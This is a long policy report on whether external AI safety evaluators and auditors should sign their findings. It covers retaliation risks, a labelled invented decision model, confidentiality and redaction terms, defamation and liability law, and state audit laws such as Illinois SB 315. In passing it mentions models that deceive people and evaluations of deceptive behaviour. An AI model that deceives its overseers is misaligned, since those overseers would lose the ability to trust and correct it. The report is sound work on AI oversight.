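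Job moves between companies and evaluators are well documented, and the careers of Barnes and Hedley are examples. The claim that these moves make reviewers go easy on future employers is conjecture. Koivula and Tlaie present it as a risk and give no AI case, though they cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives biased findings towards management. The evaluators who spoke to CNBC and Reuters don't describe anyone who lost a job offer over a signed finding either. Such a case would be hard to document, because employers seldom explain why they didn't call a candidate back.

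The market could shrink further. Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The rule would be meant to stop secrets from reaching a competitor, but it would also make each embedded evaluator more dependent on one company's goodwill.

This fear is a reason both for and against signing. A name lets other companies avoid a harsh reviewer, which is a reason to stay anonymous. But it also lets the public notice when a lenient reviewer joins the company they reviewed six months later. If only the institution signs, people outside won't notice that move unless they know who was on the team.

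### Retaliation

People who test public products without an agreement have reported penalties. Mearian, a technology journalist, wrote in 2024 that, according to researchers, AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some kinds of evaluation. The researchers were then gathering signatures for an open letter asking companies for legal and technical protection for good-faith research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced the letter, and OpenAI widened its own protections in response to an early draft. Anonymity helps these researchers because a company that doesn't know who wrote a critical post can't easily find the author's account.

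Fear can also stop people from reporting anything. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says that independent evaluators lack legal protection and a proper channel for their findings. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, which summarises the same work, says that many researchers therefore keep flaws to themselves or tell only one developer when others have the same flaw. Deb Raji, who has worked as an auditor, also complained about the lack of protection at an event that Princeton CITP summarises, but the summary gives no instance of a company retaliating against her or anyone else.

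Employees of the developers raised the problem earlier and more publicly. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, some under their own names and others anonymously. In Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), the signatories say that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, given earlier cases in the industry. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. The mixed list was a sensible compromise, because the named signatories vouched for the letter in public and the others could support it without the same exposure.

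By contrast, everyone listed on the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 gave a name. They asked that evaluators be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and that their funding continue after an unflattering report. More than 200 researchers have signed, according to Reuters. That number shows how widespread the concern is, but it is weak evidence of whether they would sign a finding against a particular company, since nobody has much reason to single out one of 200 people who signed a general demand.

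### The dismissals at OpenAI

The case that has most alarmed evaluators is from OpenAI, which said on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them, following the Wall Street Journal, as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They weren't evaluators, but all three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions.

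Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

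Wang's account is different. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access. But she joined the others in warning that OpenAI's remaining staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups.

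OpenAI rejected the accusation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

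OpenAI's own account includes contact with an evaluator. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI punished the contact itself or a real breach of confidentiality, and the public record doesn't settle it. OpenAI has published no evidence of what the three did, and they can't easily prove that they did nothing wrong. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* relays the Wall Street Journal's first report, which didn't connect the dismissals to Korbak's role with METR. OpenAI had also dismissed two people, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes that case, in which it was also unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

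Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. That supports the company's claim that it tolerates internal criticism. But OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later, and people who were already suspicious will have concluded that it does not tolerate such criticism.

OpenAI can't dismiss METR's staff, so the episode is only indirect evidence about what a reviewer risks by signing. It is more relevant to the reviewer's sources. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and had to ask OpenAI's staff for data they couldn't retrieve themselves. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk and worry that somebody will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. So far, the evidence for this is mainly his word and that of his two colleagues. If he is right, future auditors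 will get less information whether or not they sign. An anonymous report wouldn't protect those sources either, since the company would still know which of its employees had met the auditors.

### Harassment, and being wrong alone

The case for withholding names because of public harassment rests mostly on conjecture. AI provokes strong feelings, and a named reviewer could plausibly receive threats after delaying a popular product, but the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which is quite specific about lawsuits and funding, doesn't mention harassment. Wang said that people inside OpenAI were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three dismissed researchers, but that allegation concerns a workplace dispute rather than harassment by the public.

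Bak-Coleman's post is a milder and better documented example of what can happen to people who are publicly named. He named Dattani and Hedley and questioned the independence of the organisations they are connected with. They may not have enjoyed it, but it was legitimate scrutiny of the kind that supporters of naming reviewers want, and a rule that protected reviewers from it would defeat much of the purpose of naming them.

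The fear of being wrong alone is better founded, because the science is so uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. A reviewer can therefore follow good practice and still publish a false finding.

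Besides the confusion over PHASEONE, the Hugging Face investigators reported that one of their AI assistants had left a large amount of data out of an early figure and that they hadn't noticed for some time. They expected that other errors remained. Three authors and two organisations would share responsibility for such an error, whereas Marsh, who graded all 40 answers by herself, would have to answer for one alone. The errors are documented, but it is conjecture that fear of making them keeps reviewers from signing.

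### A reviewer's decision in numbers

A small model helps to separate these pressures. Suppose that Marsh believes the pathogen safeguard fails and must decide whether to report it. She thinks the finding will hold up with probability *q*. If it does, she gains *G*, which includes professional credit and the satisfaction of having warned people. If it doesn't, she loses *L*. In either case the developer retaliates with probability *r*, at a cost to her of *C*. She reports if her expected benefit exceeds the chance of retaliation times its cost:

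*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L* > *r* × *C*

Rearranging this gives the confidence she needs before she will report:

*q* > (*L* + *r* × *C*) / (*G* + *L*)

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary points. Retaliation always takes 100 points from the reviewer. Signing adds to her gain if she is right, because she gets the credit, but it adds more to her loss if she is wrong.

| Situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Chance of retaliation | Confidence she needs |
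|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 10 | 2 | 2% | 33% |
| Signed | 14 | 10 | 5% | 62.5% |
| Signed, with a finding that hurts the developer badly | 14 | 10 | 10% | 83% |
| Signed, with no retaliation | 14 | 10 | 0% | 42% |

Suppose reviewers like Marsh have 100 possible findings. Forty are hunches, each with a 40% chance of being right, and sixty are solid, each with an 80% chance. If nobody has to sign, reviewers report all 100, and we would expect 64 to be true and 36 false. If everyone has to sign, they report only the solid findings, and we would expect 48 to be true and 12 false. Readers would notice that the share of published findings that are true had risen from 64% to 80%, but not that 16 true findings had disappeared along with 24 false ones.

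With these numbers, signing is a good trade only if missing a true finding does the public less than one and a half times as much harm as publishing a false one. For a safeguard against biological weapons, the harm from a missed failure could be far above that limit. But false alarms also do serious harm if they lead developers and governments to ignore evaluators.

Retaliation does more damage than the penalty for error because it falls on true and false findings alike, while the penalty falls mainly on weak ones, as it should. A developer also has more reason to retaliate when a finding threatens a launch. At a 10% chance of retaliation, Marsh needs to be 83% sure, so even the solid findings go unpublished. At 20%, the expected loss is 20 points and the most she can gain is 14, so she would stay silent even if she were certain. She might care more about warning people of a grave danger,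 but to report a solid finding at that level of risk, she would have to value being right at more than 27.5 points, about twice as much as before.

If protection eliminated retaliation, as in the last row of the table, Marsh would need to be 42% sure of a finding to report it. She would still drop the hunches but would report every solid finding, however much it hurt the developer.

In the model, signing doesn't change how hard Marsh works, which is probably wrong. A reviewer about to sign a hunch has good reason to test it further. If she has time, she can write another 200 requests and find out whether the safeguard really fails. Signing then leads her to gather better evidence instead of dropping the hunch. If she has only the four business days that SecureBio got for Astra, she may have to choose between publishing the hunch and dropping it before she can test it further. Wijk and colleagues,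 for example, needed a third visit to learn what PHASEONE meant.

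## What do confidentiality agreements and liability law mean for a reviewer who signs?

Before a developer shows outsiders anything private, it requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The wording of that agreement determines how much evidence a reviewer can publish with a signed finding. Liability law determines whom the developer or an injured member of the public can sue. Leaving the reviewer's name off the report usually gives little protection, because the developer already knows who did the work.

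### What counts as confidential

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts, which it called illustrative, from its contracts with outside testers. They define "confidential information" to include what OpenAI discloses about its business and technology, the outputs of any model it hasn't released, the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. If Ellen Marsh, the invented microbiologist, had worked under these terms, her grades for the model's 40 answers would have been the developer's confidential information as soon as she wrote them down. She also couldn't have told readers which terms prevented her from publishing the grades.

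The extracts allow testers to publish for research and education if OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. OpenAI explained that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause lists no grounds for refusal, so OpenAI can in effect veto publication. Another extract ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version of the technology without approval.

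With a right of redaction, by contrast, the developer can remove particular information but the evaluator publishes the rest. How much better this is for the evaluator depends on how the agreement defines confidential information. If the definition covers every result from an unreleased model, the developer can still remove all the numbers.

Under the first extract, a model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date on which the tester proposes to publish. If a critical finding persuaded the company to cancel a release, both the model and the finding would stay non-public. The reviewer would then get no public credit for the finding, even though it may have prevented more harm than findings that can be published.

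A developer can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit, such as Northfield's list of prompts that extract pathogen advice. But the length matters, because a delay without a deadline would give the developer another veto over publication.

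### A conclusion without its evidence

Suppose Northfield has full editorial control of its report, except that the developer can redact non-public information. The developer leaves the conclusion alone but removes the failure count (12 in 40) and the descriptions of the requests and the model's answers. The published finding reads: "In our judgement, the safeguard does not perform as the developer claims. The developer removed evidence that was important to this conclusion."

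A journalist sees Marsh's name on the report and asks her how often the safeguard failed. She can't answer, explain what counted as a failure, or respond to the suggestion that her requests were unrealistic, so she may look evasive even if she is right. The confidential information belongs to the company, which is free to release the flattering part, so it may announce that it measured a refusal rate of 97% in its own tests.

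METR was in a similar position after Anthropic redacted its study of AI-driven acceleration. But as an organisation, METR has a record that readers can consult and can choose who answers questions, while Marsh would have to defend her own competence without the material that demonstrates it.

The right to say that something is missing helps somewhat, because readers then know that the report is thin because of the developer and not for lack of evidence. The right is more useful if the reviewer can also say whether the missing material was important, since a company might remove ten trivial details or the one result that the conclusions depend on. A second safeguard is to give the full text to somebody else. METR did a version of this in its four-company exercise, when it prepared a private report for each developer before it wrote the public one. This let the developers check the evidence,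 but no one independent of them could.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

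The companies worried that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators work. The worry is legitimate, but another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, how a model was trained may be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model deceives people.

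Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately characterise all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while it established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

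The replies confirm part of the story, so it doesn't rest only on anonymous sources. By Anthropic's account, the least established evaluators have the least freedom, although they have the most to gain from a reputation for independence. A reviewer who signs a new firm's first report on Anthropic may be signing a text that the company approved, and readers should know that. The terms OpenAI described are clearly better than those in its 2025 extracts, which required written approval. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters didn't name the developer, and such a clause is compatible with the terms OpenAI described.

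Companies and evaluators have to settle these terms among themselves because no agreed standard exists. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September, lists independent evaluation as one of its four measures but does not specify how it should be conducted.

### Anthropic's written commitment

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) contains more generous terms for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Reviewers receive a version from which Anthropic has removed only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated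 them.

The reviewers must also judge Anthropic's redactions in its public report. They assess whether the stated reasons are good, whether the company has fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether the hidden material is important to any disagreement between them and Anthropic. A reviewer who signs such a review could tell the public that they disagree with Anthropic and that their reason is in the redacted material. This is much better than silence, although readers would still have to take the reviewer's word for it.

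The commitment requires Anthropic to complete a full external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has redacted the report significantly. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review. Otherwise Anthropic says only that it will work towards regular reviews, and it calls the practice an experiment. Section 3.6 also doesn't cover embedded evaluation as such, so Anthropic can approve a new embedded firm's reports without breaking the commitment.

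Section 3.6 bars the individuals who conduct a review, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. It doesn't require individual names, so the public can't check compliance if the organisation doesn't identify these people. The rule also covers only ties to Anthropic, so Marsh's shares in a competitor would not disqualify her.

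### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but the assessors' statements show that the terms differ.

The most detailed example is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff are to spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce has editorial control of the report, but OpenAI can read it before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's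 board, so at least one body outside management will see the evidence.

The only outright prohibition Transluce accepted is on publishing results about internal-only models, although it will work with at least one. The 2025 problem remains, because if Transluce's work led OpenAI to keep a dangerous model in-house, only OpenAI and the committee would read the details.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part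 of the pilot.

An unusual clause bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from a reviewer who misunderstood an offhand remark. It also means that Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard before publishing it, and OpenAI might guess the source if it knows which employees met the assessors.

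| Terms | Can the developer block a report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, contract extracts, November 2025 | Yes, publication needs written approval | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | The contract terms are themselves confidential |
| Anthropic, section 3.6, July 2026 | Reviewers are free to publish apart from confidential information | Details such as architecture, cost or size | Whether Anthropic's redactions of its own report are justified and important |
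| Transluce, pilot at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it | Not for an unfavourable finding alone | Confidential information, including evidence | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

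Critics have focused on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves each team member. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was able to complain by early December, while the pilot was still running, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

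OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but OpenAI could also reject someone whose last report it disliked, which matters to a reviewer deciding whether to sign. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, but its statement does not include a similar promise about rejected staff.

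### Breach of contract and trade secrets

A developer that accuses an evaluator of breaking a confidentiality agreement can sue whoever agreed to it, usually the evaluator's organisation unless its staff signed undertakings of their own. A freelance specialist who signed the agreement as an individual is personally liable. Under both Californian and English law, a court can award damages and order the defendant not to publish. Leaving a reviewer's name off the findings doesn't change this liability, because the breach is the disclosure and the developer can see from its copy of the contract who agreed to it.

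Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue a person who discloses a trade secret they had a duty to protect, even if only their employer signed the contract. A court can double the damages if the disclosure was wilful and malicious, and a separate federal provision makes theft of trade secrets a crime. Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it, so an embarrassing fact doesn't automatically qualify. But a developer could argue that the details of how its safeguard works, or fails, are valuable to a competitor.

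In the numerical example of Marsh's decision, signing raised the chance of retaliation from 2% to 5%, but it should barely change the chance of these two kinds of lawsuit. Who would pay matters more to her. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, but independent contractors need an indemnity in their own contracts. Professional liability insurance often excludes obligations that the insured took on by contract, and California law bars insurers from covering wilful wrongdoing. Transluce's list of terms mentions computing costs, devices and desks, but no indemnity from OpenAI.

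### Defamation

A developer that considers a critical finding false and damaging could also sue the reviewer who wrote it, the organisation that published it, or both. An unsigned report leaves the author just as liable, although the developer may find it convenient to sue only the organisation. A pseudonym such as Halyard gives more protection but not immunity. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a Californian appeal court held that a plaintiff seeking to unmask an anonymous critic must first produce enough evidence to support the claim.

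American defamation law favours the reviewer. A leading AI company would probably count as a public figure in a debate about the safety of its products, so to win it would have to prove that the reviewer knew the finding was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest grading mistake wouldn't be enough. California also lets defendants ask for early dismissal of weak suits over speech on public issues and recover their legal costs if they succeed.

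Redaction could weaken one important defence to a defamation claim, that the finding is an opinion. American courts generally protect an opinion when the speaker sets out the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge for themselves. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the words "in my opinion" don't protect a statement that implies false facts. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 protects an honest opinion only if the statement indicates its basis, at least in general terms. A reviewer who writes "The safeguard fails on 12 of 40 requests, which in my view refutes the claim" easily meets this condition. If the evidence is blacked out and readers see only "In my judgement, the safeguard is inadequate", the statement might not meet it.

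However, a developer that had itself removed the evidence would make an unattractive plaintiff. If it had also approved the final text, it would find it very hard to sue, because consent is a defence to defamation in both countries. Publication review therefore gives the reviewer some legal protection but reduces their independence. If the developer does sue, media liability insurance may pay for the defence, but these policies usually exclude statements that the insured knew were false.

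### Negligence towards people who relied on the audit

A mistaken favourable finding is usually more dangerous to people outside the developer than a mistaken critical one. If Northfield finds no failures, a company deploys the model because of that result, and somebody gets hurt, the victim might argue that Northfield tested carelessly. If Northfield instead raises a false alarm, the harm falls mainly on the developer, who would seek a remedy under contract or defamation law.

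We can only guess how a court would apply existing cases to an AI audit, but two Californian decisions show where it would probably draw the line on liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. An appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had lost money after relying on an audit of a computer company. The state's supreme court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to the client, though people the auditor specifically meant to influence can still sue for negligent misrepresentation. Members of the general public who lose money therefore have a weak claim, while someone physically injured after relying on an endorsement has a better one.

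In California, employees are generally responsible for their own negligence whether they sign or not, though victims usually prefer to sue the employer, who has more money. A signature may matter more in England, where courts ask whether an employee personally assumed responsibility for a statement. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable for a careless valuation he had signed. He had to pay because his firm's owner was bankrupt and the firm's insurance had lapsed. A Northfield reviewer in London could reasonably ask for written confirmation that the insurance covers individual staff and continues after they leave or the organisation closes.

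### Do whistleblower laws cover auditors?

California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, protects some people who report dangers, but it probably doesn't cover outside auditors. It forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition doesn't mention contractors or auditors, and is most naturally read as covering only the developer's own staff. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who did this kind of work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

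SB 53 protects even covered employees only when they report to certain recipients, such as the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It doesn't protect someone who publishes a signed finding. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees against their own employers, so it would help a METR researcher whom METR fired for reporting a crime to the authorities, but not one whom OpenAI denied further access.

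Federal trade-secret law does protect contractors in one situation, when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Marsh could use this protection if she believed the developer had lied in a legally required filing. She couldn't use it if the model was dangerous but the developer had broken no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees, and would cover some dangers even when no existing law had been broken.

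The European Union goes furthest. Its Whistleblower Directive covers the self-employed and people who work for contractors and suppliers, if they learned of a breach through their work. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. The authority that receives a report must keep the person's identity confidential, which in effect gives the person a sealed identity. The directive protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

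Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction between insiders and outsiders. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Section 3.6 gives outside reviewers the freedom to publish but contains no promise that Anthropic will invite them back.

### Testers without an invitation

People who test public products from home have no contract to negotiate, but they could be prosecuted or sued under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law so that people don't break it merely by using access they already have for an improper purpose. Breaking a chatbot's terms of service therefore probably doesn't violate the Act by itself. A researcher who opens a new account after the company has banned the old one is in a weaker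 position, because in 2016 a federal appeal court in California ruled against a firm that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had explicitly told it to stop.

The company can sue the tester and perhaps an organisation that directed the work. An anonymous tester is harder to sue, though the company can ask a court to make an internet provider identify the account holder. Independent testers often have no employer to indemnify them and no professional insurance.

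A 2024 letter from researchers, which the Knight First Amendment Institute announced, proposed two safe harbours for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue them. Under the technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend their accounts for the testing, or would at least give them a fair appeal. But a company's promise can't bind prosecutors or any other company whose system the tester enters.

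Progress since then has been patchy. The US Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but its policy concerns security flaws and might not cover a test of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt AI safety research from the law against bypassing technical locks. They reasoned that researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from that law. In 2025, the Stanford proposal for coordinated flaw reporting again called for legal safe harbours, a standard report form and a way to notify every developer affected by the same flaw. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, but ministers said in late 2025 that they were considering one.

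American testers still depend mainly on company policies and prosecutors' restraint. In September 2026, more than two years after the first letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories again asked for protection from lawsuits. Company policies also come with conditions. OpenAI asks people who report a vulnerability not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. Halyard could meet that condition without giving a real name, but would have to trust OpenAI not to trace the account.

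## Which laws and standards require AI auditors to be identified?

Developers and evaluators mostly decide whether to name anyone in an audit of a frontier model. In the United States, only Illinois has passed a law that will limit that choice, and the first audits under it aren't due until 2028. The lead auditor will have to sign the report, which must list everyone who worked on it. European law already goes slightly further for large online platforms, though not for AI models as such. Most other laws and standards deal with conflicts of interest or require an organisation to be identified, and reviewers can comply with nearly all of them without making their names public.

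### The signature in California's vetoed bill

California's vetoed *SB 1047* would have made developers of the most powerful models hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor's report would have had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, describe any breaches, recommend improvements and carry "the signature of the lead auditor". The audit clause didn't require the names of anyone else on the team.

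The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state's attorney general, who could ask for the full text. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. An auditor's name doesn't fit easily under any of these, so the public would probably have learned who signed.

The bill also required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement had to include contact details for any third parties the company had relied on to check its compliance. So the auditor and the developer each needed at least one person to answer for their claims, but that person might know little about the detail. If Northfield, the invented non-profit, had done such an audit, its director could have signed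 as lead auditor, and the report would not have had to mention Ellen Marsh, who wrote and graded the 40 pathogen requests.

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and dropped both the audit requirement and the signature requirement that went with it. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, included an annual third-party audit, in wording that seems to have come largely from SB 1047, but legislators removed the audit before they passed the bill. The enacted law, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require one.

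Both laws kept a weaker duty, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could meet this duty without naming any reviewers. The law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three states, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls the duty a self-described policy commitment.

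### Illinois names the whole team

The Illinois legislature brought back the signature requirement in SB 315 and added a list of names. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. The audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An independent third party must audit each company's compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

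As Latham & Watkins summarise the Act, the auditor's report must include:

- a list of the personnel involved in the audit;
- any conflicts of interest those people have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditors reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* shows that the bill already included the list of personnel before Pritzker signed it. The list would put Marsh's name in the report alongside the director's. But Latham's summary describes no requirement that the report state who did what, so a reader could easily assume she was one of ten people who checked each other's work.

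A list of names without roles can mislead. In 2025, the international network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan staff built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and the report credits them as co-authors. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, including the main testing and analysis. Because the list of authors did not show who controlled the tests, Adan and colleagues recorded credit separately from independence when they coded such projects.

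The public may not see the names in the Illinois reports. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Latham writes only of "appropriate redactions". If these can include names, the developer would decide, at least at first, whether readers learn who criticized it. An auditor worried about losing future work might also ask the developer to remove the names, and the developer might be glad to agree.

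In that case, officials might not receive the names either. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full report on request, but Latham describes only redacted copies going to the Illinois authorities. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, so an investigator with the power to demand documents could presumably still get the names. A journalist would have more trouble, because the Act exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

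The Illinois duty also applies only to audits of whether a developer has complied with the Act, including its own published safety framework. If the same developer separately invites Northfield to test a safeguard, nobody has to sign the result. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could likewise keep "METR" as their only signature. Before deploying a new model, a large developer must describe how third-party evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to name the people who did the work.

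No law required the three signatures on the Hugging Face report either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the attack didn't even trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

The Illinois law's requirements for auditors could also weaken the naming rule, because very few firms will probably be able to carry out the first audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and be financially independent of the developer. Latham expects these requirements to limit the choice considerably at first, since financial auditors may lack the expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If some of the few who qualify refuse to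 appear on a public list, developers will find it even harder to hire an auditor, though there is no evidence yet that this will happen. People in so small a field could also often guess a name that a company had redacted, so redaction would mainly hide it from outsiders.

The other feature is an exemption for developers who follow equivalent federal rules. The state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules, and developers can then comply with that instead. If the federal version required an audit but no list of personnel, and the agency still considered it equivalent, developers who used it would no longer have to name the personnel. No such federal audit rule exists so far. Goyal and colleagues mention federal proposals to require audits of frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) reached the House of Representatives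 in July 2026, but as a bill it has no legal force.

### California's register of auditors

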